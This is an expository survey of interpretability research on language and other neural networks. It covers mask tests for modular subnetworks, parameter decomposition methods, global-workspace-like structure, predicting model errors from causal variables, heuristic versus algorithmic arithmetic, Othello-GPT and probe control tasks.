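The rotated network passes this test. We need only the two weights that leave x1 and the two that enter y1 to compute y1, and only the other four to compute y2. Each set of four works without the other, even though they share both hidden units.

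Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and output the last two digits of each sum. The ideal solution might use the same adder for both pairs. They tested a feedforward network, which received one pair at a time, and an LSTM, a recurrent network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, first sum | Feedforward, second sum | LSTM, first sum | LSTM, second sum |
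|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for the first sum | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for the first sum | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Those for the second sum | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for the second sum | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 percent. The networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Another experiment used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, with an extra input specifying the operation. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation.

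The researchers suggest that reusing an adder is hard because the network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same weights in the same form. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving information, so the weights that move it also tend to change it.

They found a similar lack of reuse in SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. They trained a network on all kinds of command, then learned a mask on a set that included "jump" alone but not in combinations. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for "jump", and the remaining network did badly on the combinations left out of that set. The full network apparently used some weights only for particular combinations, although the same rules cover them all.

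Image classifiers also had weights for single classes. After the researchers removed the weights needed only to recognize aeroplanes, a network trained on CIFAR-10 often labeled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to test whether networks split a task into simpler ones. In one task, a network was given four pictures, each showing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or match each picture to a stored template for the combination.

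They learned a mask for "inside" and tested the weights it kept on two sets of pictures. The odd picture broke only the "inside" rule in the first set and only the "touching" rule in the second. If the network checks the rules separately, the weights for "inside" should do better on the first set, and the network without those weights should do better on the second. If the network uses a single template, neither should do better on one set than on the other.

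Lepori and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of image network, and on a small version of BERT with rules about grammatical agreement. Many of the networks had separate subnetworks for the simpler tasks, though most did not divide the work perfectly. Language models first trained on general text had separate subnetworks more consistently. These findings are compatible with the double-addition result, because a network can do different jobs in separate subnetworks and still fail to reuse one solution when the same job is repeated.

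The mask test's result also depends on the basis. If we add another copying layer to our two paths and rotate both hidden layers by 45 degrees, the first layer mixes the two signals, the middle weights copy h1 and h2, and the last layer separates the signals. Each middle weight carries half of each signal. A mask for y1 must therefore keep both middle weights, and inverting it also cuts off y2. The test detects no separate parts, even though the network computes the same outputs as two separate paths.

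A mask shows that some set of weights is enough for a job, but not that the full network does the job that way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a similar concern about learned masks in general. If the removed weights don't matter, the network should still do the job if we remove only some of them or just weaken them, but earlier mask methods did not train for that.

### Splitting the weights themselves

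The middle layer of the rotated network has two separable parts, but they aren't individual weights. Its matrix is the sum of two others:

| | From h1 | From h2 |
|---|---|---|
| To first unit, part A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To second unit, part A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To first unit, part B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| To second unit, part B | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Part A passes on the signal from x1 and blocks the one from x2. Part B does the reverse. Removing B leaves y1 intact, so we have recovered the two paths. Parameter decomposition methods search for parts like these in trained networks.

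*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component is a complete set of values for the network's weights, and the components must add up to the original weights. For each input, APD estimates which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains those to reproduce the original output together, without the rest. It also favours simple components. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, is less suitable because it handles one layer at a time and can't separate more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions.

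In APD, every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a method, SPD, that uses much smaller pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that SPD also learns how important each piece is instead of keeping a fixed number of pieces. Each piece has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives a way to think of this form: the piece reads how far the incoming activations point along v, then writes that amount along u. Parts A and B above both have this form.

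The 2026 successor in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of the input. The method may then multiply the piece by any number from g to 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay as it is, while one with g = 0 can be weakened or removed. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

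- the change in the model's predictions when the multipliers are random
- the change when an adversary chooses the multipliers to do as much damage as possible
- the total importance of all the pieces
- an extra penalty for pieces that are important on many tokens
- the size of whatever is left after subtracting the pieces from the original weights

Total importance favors parts A and B over a split with one copying weight in each part. When only x1 is active, the first split needs only A, while the other needs both of its parts. If x1 and x2 were always active together, both splits would need two parts and this term couldn't distinguish them. The resulting split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

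The extra penalty discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. If a piece is fully important on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n log2(1 + n). Total importance is 100 whether one piece does two jobs on 50 tokens each or two pieces do one job each, but the penalty is about 666 for the single piece and about 567 in total for the two pieces.

Choosing the multipliers adversarially is meant to rule out a lookup table. Someone could make a separate set of weights for each training example that gives the original output on that example, then add one more component so that they all sum to the network's weights. Keeping only the component made for each example would reproduce every output without revealing anything about the network. But the other components would interfere if some of them were left in, so this decomposition fails when an adversary chooses which ones stay.

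### What the pieces recover

Researchers can check these methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already know. Parameter decomposition has found the right mechanisms when they were spread over several units or layers, when one mechanism needed several dimensions, and when the network stored more features than it had dimensions. It also found the induction heads in a small transformer trained to continue repeated sequences.

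One theoretical example shows why the extra penalty is needed. It packs 64 small circuits, in eight groups of eight, into layers of 21 units. The circuits in a group can add up to a single piece of the form uvᵀ, so without the penalty a method could stop at eight pieces without separating the 64 circuits.

The largest model in the published work on VPD has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. VPD split the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 did anything. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token. Many pieces had a recognisable role, and the researchers changed how the model predicted emoticons by editing a single piece. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, so the heads that engineers design into a transformer may not be its natural parts.

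The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, and using all the pieces raised it to 2.72. Using only the pieces marked as important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after about 8 to 12 percent of its training.

The adversarial test went worse. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search for damaging multipliers, 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. So certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can wreck the model's predictions. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit tiny accidental effects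 that never add up in normal use. But they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. And a list of pieces leaves out how they interact at a GELU unit, so it is not yet an algorithm. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tries to reduce the work by looking only for the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. That would suit a question about one behaviour, but it does not divide the whole network.

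### The same skull, drawn two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have almost identical outputs but very different internals. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, so we can view its behaviour as a picture too.

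The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations. Users saw fifteen pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the site made altered copies of the networks that generated them. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then trained another network with the same layout from random weights until it generated the same picture.

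In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry.

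They call the trained network's internals fractured, because it computes the same thing separately in different places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. By these definitions, the double-addition networks were fractured but not very entangled.

The trained network probably doesn't look disordered just because of the coordinates used to describe it. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates, based on the directions in which the activations vary most, and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while random changes to the bred network still produced meaningful variations. They didn't test every possible set of coordinates, so another rotation might still make the trained network look orderly.

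Generalising from the skull to large models is much harder. Picbreeder's users chose among altered copies, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced interesting pictures. Varying the weights tests for almost exactly that property. The trained network only had to match one picture at every pixel, and its training didn't reward it for using symmetry. A language model is trained on far more varied data than it can memorise, so its training may do more to favour reusing what it learns. Ordinary training can also find a shared solution, as in the modular addition networks that place all their inputs on the same few circles.

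Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis, and don't say that ordinary training must always produce this result. Their evidence from language models includes two sums by GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that the model used different procedures for different objects. But a single shared procedure could also fail if the word "chickens" interfered with reading the numbers. Lepori and colleagues make a similar point that a system that handles colour and shape separately might still label a blue circle red if it assigned blue a very low probability.

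Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Kumar and colleagues reply that the internals may still be fractured, as they are in the network trained to draw the skull, whose output is perfect. That is possible, but then only evidence from inside the models can support the hypothesis. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up on how networks forget old tasks, again takes its orderly examples from Picbreeder, so it is still unclear where else the contrast holds.

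### A shared workspace

Separate parts still have to exchange information. Global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where it is available to many of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that something similar has developed in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

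The Jacobian lens calculates how a small change to the activations in a layer affects the chance that the model will produce a given token, immediately or later. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. "J-space" consists of the activations you can make by combining a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was strong just before the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. This result is partly built into the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part made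 up only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. Swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5 percent.

They also tested whether the model could represent a concept internally when instructed to, use it in reasoning it did not write out, and apply different operations to the same concept. Removing the strongest J-space directions had almost no effect on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, but it severely impaired performance on tasks that need an unstated intermediate step. Heavy removal reduced accuracy on one set of such questions almost to zero.

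This resembles half of a mask test. Removing the J-space harms reasoning and spares simple classification, but the researchers didn't find other directions whose removal does the opposite. Reasoning tasks might just be more fragile. Removing random directions did much less harm, so general damage doesn't explain the result, but the tasks might still differ in how much they depend on the same machinery.

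Three structural signatures support the comparison with a workspace. The first is that the J-space carries meaningful content only in a band of layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Most measurements of this band use the lens, so they could reflect its limitations. In one experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers blended the input for one country's name with that for another and tracked the activations through the layers. The activations changed gradually with the blend in early layers, but from about 38 percent of the way through, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

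The second signature is limited capacity. About 25 of the directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for no more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were visible in the J-space at any point. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were visible after the first few, including some it hadn't read yet, which suggests that it was representing the category.

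The third is broadcast. In the middle layers, the MLP blocks amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copied J-space content between tokens. When the researchers disabled those heads, the model reported a concept planted in its activations 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent, while its most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't lower the reporting rate.

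These results are good evidence for a shared format that many components can read, but a shared format is not a separate part. The J-space directions may together span the whole residual stream, in which case no rotation would put the J-space in some coordinates and everything else in the others. The J-space is distinctive because few of its directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of self-contained modules, which the original theory requires. The broadcast they measured runs forward through the layers, whereas the brain's workspace sends information back to the processes that feed it.

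Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers while the study was changing, and that some of its later findings came partly in response. Their commentary is expert scrutiny of the claim, but an independent test would require another team to look for the same signatures, preferably in models Anthropic didn't build.

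## Prediction on new inputs as a criterion of structure

Geiger and colleagues think any causally faithful mapping is enough to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. We can use even a complicated mapping to work out how to control the system and what each intervention would change. But researchers usually want to predict how a system will handle untried inputs or respond to more training, and only some mappings help with that.

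### Shapes, faces and arrows

The child in the example passes the two-pairs test with shapes and faces. She may be able to compare any two things, or she may have learned separately which of the four possible pairs of happy and sad faces match. Either way, she seems to run circuit M, with B2 representing whether the faces match. As long as she sees only shapes and faces, B2 takes the same values under both hypotheses, so even a psychologist who could change values inside her head couldn't tell which is right.

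Testing with pairs of arrows can distinguish the two. A general comparison would cover arrows, as the first section explained, but a list of faces gives B2 no value for a pair of arrows, so she would have to guess. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that B2 represented at best sameness among faces, and never sameness in general.

We can test the thirteen-unit network the same way. Its inputs have been 0s and 1s, so we now use 5 for an up arrow and 8 for a down arrow. On the input (1, 1, 5, 8), the first pair matches and the arrows don't. The differences are 0 and 3, the output is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, and the network gives the correct answer, "no". If we replace the first two hidden units with their values from an input that starts with 1, 0, neither pair matches, and M predicts "yes". The sum is now 2 − 3.96, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network answers "yes", as predicted.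 We read B1 and B2 from the hidden units the same way as before, although we chose that reading with only 0s and 1s in mind.

A mapping with a separate entry for each of the sixteen original inputs would not predict what the network does with the arrows. We could add entries for the arrows, but only after seeing what the network did with them.

Sutter and colleagues ran into the same problem in real models. Their non-linear maps worked on unseen prompts with names from the maps' training data, but failed on prompts with new names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for the order of names.

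Geiger and colleagues therefore want the algorithm's variables to correspond to values the system itself uses. They think this is part of the reason to prefer linear maps, though they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

A similar problem arises with further training. Suppose the rules change so that a square and a diamond now count as the same shape. Circuit M only has to change the rule for B1. In M*, changing the rule for D1 does nothing, because nothing uses D1, so M* has to relearn the rule for D2, which takes all four inputs. Someone who had translated M* into M would wrongly expect changing D1 to be enough.

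### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's internal variables helps to predict its mistakes. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and five tasks:

- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango
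- deciding whether a price lies between two others
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark
- following an instruction, in a test called UnlearnHP

For each task, they took an algorithm proposed in earlier work and used distributed alignment search to find the algorithm's variables in the model on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

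In the names task, the algorithm's variable records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, saves the activations that hold this variable when the model runs on the new prompt, then inserts them into its runs on several old prompts that it is known to answer correctly. If the saved value is "first", the model should now give the first name in each old prompt, whatever it answered before. The more often it does so, the more we trust its answer to the new prompt.

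Huang and colleagues compared this with two common approaches. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe on the activations that hold the causal variable.

They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for confidence and the two probes on changed prompts.

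| Task and change | Model's accuracy (%) | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96 → 91 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Prices, typing errors | 96 → 80 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Names, another language | 98 → 83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Names, reworded | 98 → 71 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Facts, another language | 90 → 86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
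| Facts, different examples in prompt | 90 → 78 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Exam questions, new option symbols | 65 → 60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65 → 55 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Instruction, longer | 97 → 96 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Instruction, reworded | 97 → 92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The probe on the last token scored 0.82 on ordinary prompts for the names task, but did worse than guessing on reworded prompts. It had presumably learned some sign of correctness that happened to hold for the original wording.

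The causal variable gave a better probe on the first three tasks, but made no real difference on the last two. Huang and colleagues note that a causal variable sometimes sits at the last token too, which may explain the lack of difference. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over the earlier methods. It had no advantage over confidence on MMLU's ordinary prompts, probably because questions on law and abstract algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of what the model does.

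In these experiments, a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally went with better predictions, but the link disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a high IIA but did little to predict whether an answer would be right. BERT's perfect score for the wrong variable suggests how this can happen. If a layer contains the information needed for the answer but the model hasn't yet combined it, a swap will work even on prompts where a later layer makes a mistake.

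This is good evidence that causal variables can carry over to new prompts, but the method has limits. Someone has to propose the algorithm first, and the search finds only linear encodings. The method predicts whether an answer is right, but not which wrong answer the model will give. If the model reached the right answer to an unusual prompt in a different way, the method would probably wrongly predict an error.

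### Models as collections of narrow rules

Huang and colleagues assume that a model that answers reliably has a systematic solution. Many researchers doubt this and think language models rely on a very large number of narrow rules.

Cunningham's unfinished draft *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. He expects models to be much better at chess than at "chmess", chess with slightly different rules, whereas a person would be only somewhat better. He allows that a model can also succeed at a rare task by breaking it into common ones. For example, few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each part is a familiar kind of question.

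The theory needs a way to measure similarity before anyone sees the results. If we call a task "similar" because the model succeeded at it, no result could disprove the theory. The theory also allows for the model breaking tasks into parts, which would make it somewhat different from a lookup table, since combining known procedures in new ways takes more than finding stored answers.

Rules can easily seem to fit a network when we choose them after seeing its predictions. An n-gram rule predicts the next word from a few of the words before it. *Understanding Transformers via Ngram Statistics* reports that a set of such rules can match up to 79 percent of a transformer's top predictions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But the match depends on picking a suitable rule for each prediction once the prediction is known. The paper calls this a description of the predictions,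 and reserves "explanation" for an account that lets us work out in advance which rule will apply and why. Only an explanation in that sense would pass a test on new inputs.

### Narrow rules in arithmetic

Better evidence for narrow rules comes from inside the models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, they used activation patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on their measure. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5 percent) were enough for each operation.

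Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important units into types like these and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

A few weak rules can together pick out one answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule that favours answers from 130 to 160 leaves only 158, which is correct.

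When the researchers removed every unit of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent. It fell less on other problems. Several types of rule support each answer, so accuracy didn't collapse.

On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but in total they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Someone who only counted the rules for a new problem, and expected mistakes where there were few, would therefore have made the wrong prediction.

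When Pythia first became good at arithmetic during training, the same kinds of rule already accounted for most of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these rules had replaced another method.

### A helix in the same models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent.

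Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles, like a point on a spiral staircase. They call this shape a helix. For a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

cos(360a/T) and sin(360a/T), with angles in degrees.

The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With the line, that makes nine coordinates for each number.

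The proposed algorithm is the clock from the work on modular addition. To add 27 and 64 on the circle with period 10, we add angles of 252 and 144 degrees. Their sum, 396 degrees, is the same direction as 36 degrees, the angle for numbers ending in 1. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 230.4 degrees, and their sum of 327.6 degrees is the angle for 91. The number 191 has the same angle but a different position along the line.

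In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, then build a helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the nine helix coordinates raised it by 7.21, and a standard summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. As a negative control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and it had no causal effect. Leaving some numbers out when fitting the real helix made no meaningful difference, so the shape also held for numbers it hadn't been fitted to.

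"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, though it suggests that the calculation may use trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum was also less important in Llama 3.1 than in the other models, and the paper acknowledges that the clock may be only one of several methods working together.

### How far the two accounts conflict

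The narrow rules and the helix may be partly the same thing. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the inputs to individual units in GPT-J. A unit that responds to answers ending in 8 could get that pattern from the circle with period 10, and one that responds to even numbers could get it from the circle with period 2. McCracken and colleagues give a similar account of modular addition, in which each unit favours a set of numbers and the sets together identify the answer.

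The remaining disagreement is whether the model computes a general value for the sum before the rules act on it. If it does, changing that value should change the answer in the same way for every problem with that sum. The helix experiments give this some support, especially in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism. They studied four operations, and each had many important units of its own. The helix did less well outside addition, where the standard summary beat it on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

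Small, narrow parts can together implement a general algorithm. Each XNOR gate in circuit M is equivalent to a lookup table with four rows, but together the three gates compare the results of two comparisons, which none of them could do alone. Engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Shallow procedures that use one another's results could therefore behave in almost any way, especially if the model writes out its intermediate results and makes many passes.

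This reply shows what narrow parts could do, not what a trained network has done with them. The useful difference is how often the system can reuse the same part. Someone who adds in columns needs only a 100-row table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length. A 10,000-row table of all the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 gives the same answers in that range but has no entry for 127 + 264. Both methods use a table, and we can tell them apart only by testing numbers above 99.

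### Othello and its rules

A general variable and narrow rules can exist together in one network, as they do in the one Li and colleagues trained on Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but a probe could read the state of every square from its activations. When researchers changed those activations, the network's next moves became legal for the altered board, which shows that the network had an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

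Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to find the board. Neel Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Suppose the network stores 1 for my disc and −1 for my opponent's, and a second number is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe can only add weighted values, so it can't compute the colour from these two numbers, but it can read "mine" or "theirs" from the first one.

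*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, suggests that the network works out the board using many separate rules. One unit, for instance, treats B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. The unit doesn't apply the same idea anywhere else on the board. It also responds when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers have to correct these mistakes.

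Other units detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Single units in three of the network's eight layers detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 relevant arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one group of such units usually changed the probability of the move by only a percentage point or two, so no group seems to be essential. These results don't rule out that the network also has a more compact algorithm.

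The rules may be a sensible solution for a transformer. To know which discs a move flips, you need to know who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. A person can update the board after every move, but a transformer processes all the moves in parallel. The finished board for one move becomes available in a late layer, so the early layers can't use it for the next move. Commenters on the post suggested that a collection of imperfect rules might be close to the best the network can do.

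The network has a representation of the board that we can read and change, although it seems to fill it in with hundreds of local rules. Knowing about this representation lets us predict what an intervention will do, but we would need to know the rules to predict which rare positions will lead to illegal moves. We can't tell how the network fills in the board from its success in games from the part of the game tree that Li and colleagues left out of training, because enough local rules would cover those games too.

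### Street maps

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan had learned a map of its streets. The models planned routes well. The researchers then compared the continuations the models allowed after different routes. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, while routes that end at different intersections usually shouldn't. The real street map gets a perfect score on these tests, and the models did much worse. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

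They took this as evidence that the models had no coherent map. But the reconstruction uses only outputs, so a model that has a good map but tracks its position poorly could give the same result. A driver might know every street but think she is one block further north than she is. She would then announce a left turn that exists at the next intersection but not at this one. Someone who drew a map from her announcements would add a street that isn't there, even though her own map is correct.

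*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that something like this happened in the version trained on random walks. The paper reports a highly faithful map of the streets inside that model and uses interventions to show that the model navigates with it. It attributes the model's failures to the processes that locate the model on the map and guide it through the streets.

If the new analysis is right, the earlier tests measured something real but led to the wrong diagnosis. The model still can't navigate reliably, so the earlier results are useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust its directions. But someone trying to repair the model would waste time working on its map. The new analysis covers one small, purpose-trained model, so it doesn't show that larger models have good maps or use them well. The arithmetic studies used models released by 2024, and newer models may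 add in other ways.

### Which inputs count as new

Prediction on new inputs is only as demanding as the inputs we choose. Someone who had tested Sutter and colleagues' maps only on new sentences with familiar names would have thought that the maps generalised. The table of two-digit sums passes every test on numbers below 100, even on sums the tester has never tried, because it already contains them all.

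The same holds for the real models. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, so an account that works below 100 may not work above it. Llama 3.1's tokenizer encodes each number up to 999 as a single token but splits longer ones, so the model needs an extra step to combine the pieces. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate, and a different choice could have made any of their methods look better or worse.

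We can't solve this by requiring success on every possible input, because a real mechanism can have a limited range. People who understand column addition still make mistakes with hundred-digit numbers, and a child who runs M may fail because she can't see the arrows clearly.

The thirteen-unit network has such a limit. On the input (0, 200, 0, 1), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". The differences are 200 and 1, and the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no". The network gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Tests on whole numbers from 0 to 99 could not have revealed this error.

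Counterfactual simulation gives a more precise result than the wrong answer alone, from which we might conclude that the network had never really run M. When we insert the values that stand for B1 on this input into runs on the sixteen original inputs, the network's answer agrees with M only in the eight cases where the second pair matches. If we insert the values for B2 instead, all sixteen answers agree. The network therefore represents both B1 and B2 correctly, and the fault lies in how the next layer compares a very large difference with a small one.

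## Checking the tests on random and purpose-built networks

Circuit M* is a negative control because it never uses its verdict on the first pair. The thirteen-unit network does use that verdict, so it can serve as a positive control, a system known to have the structure. A test is too lenient if M* passes it and too strict if the thirteen-unit network fails it.

Tests for large models need to be checked on both random and purpose-built networks, because nobody knows the right answer for large models in advance. Some of these checks came up earlier. Flexible alignment maps scored well even on random networks, and Filan and colleagues used shuffled weights as a baseline.

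### Random labels for probes

A powerful probe can learn a property itself, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell how much the probe contributes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" gets the label for verbs, it keeps that label in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

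In a made-up example, one probe gets 96 percent of the real labels right and 90 percent of the random ones, so its selectivity is 6 points. Another gets 94 percent and 55 percent, so its selectivity is 39 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its success is better evidence about the activations because it is much worse at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang's actual results show a similar contrast:

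| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra tenth of a point may come entirely from its greater ability to memorise. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task.

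Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from making words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its prompting method got 74.48 percent of the random labels right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair, since a random label depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually contain. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily that identity can be read from the activations as well as on how well the probe memorises.

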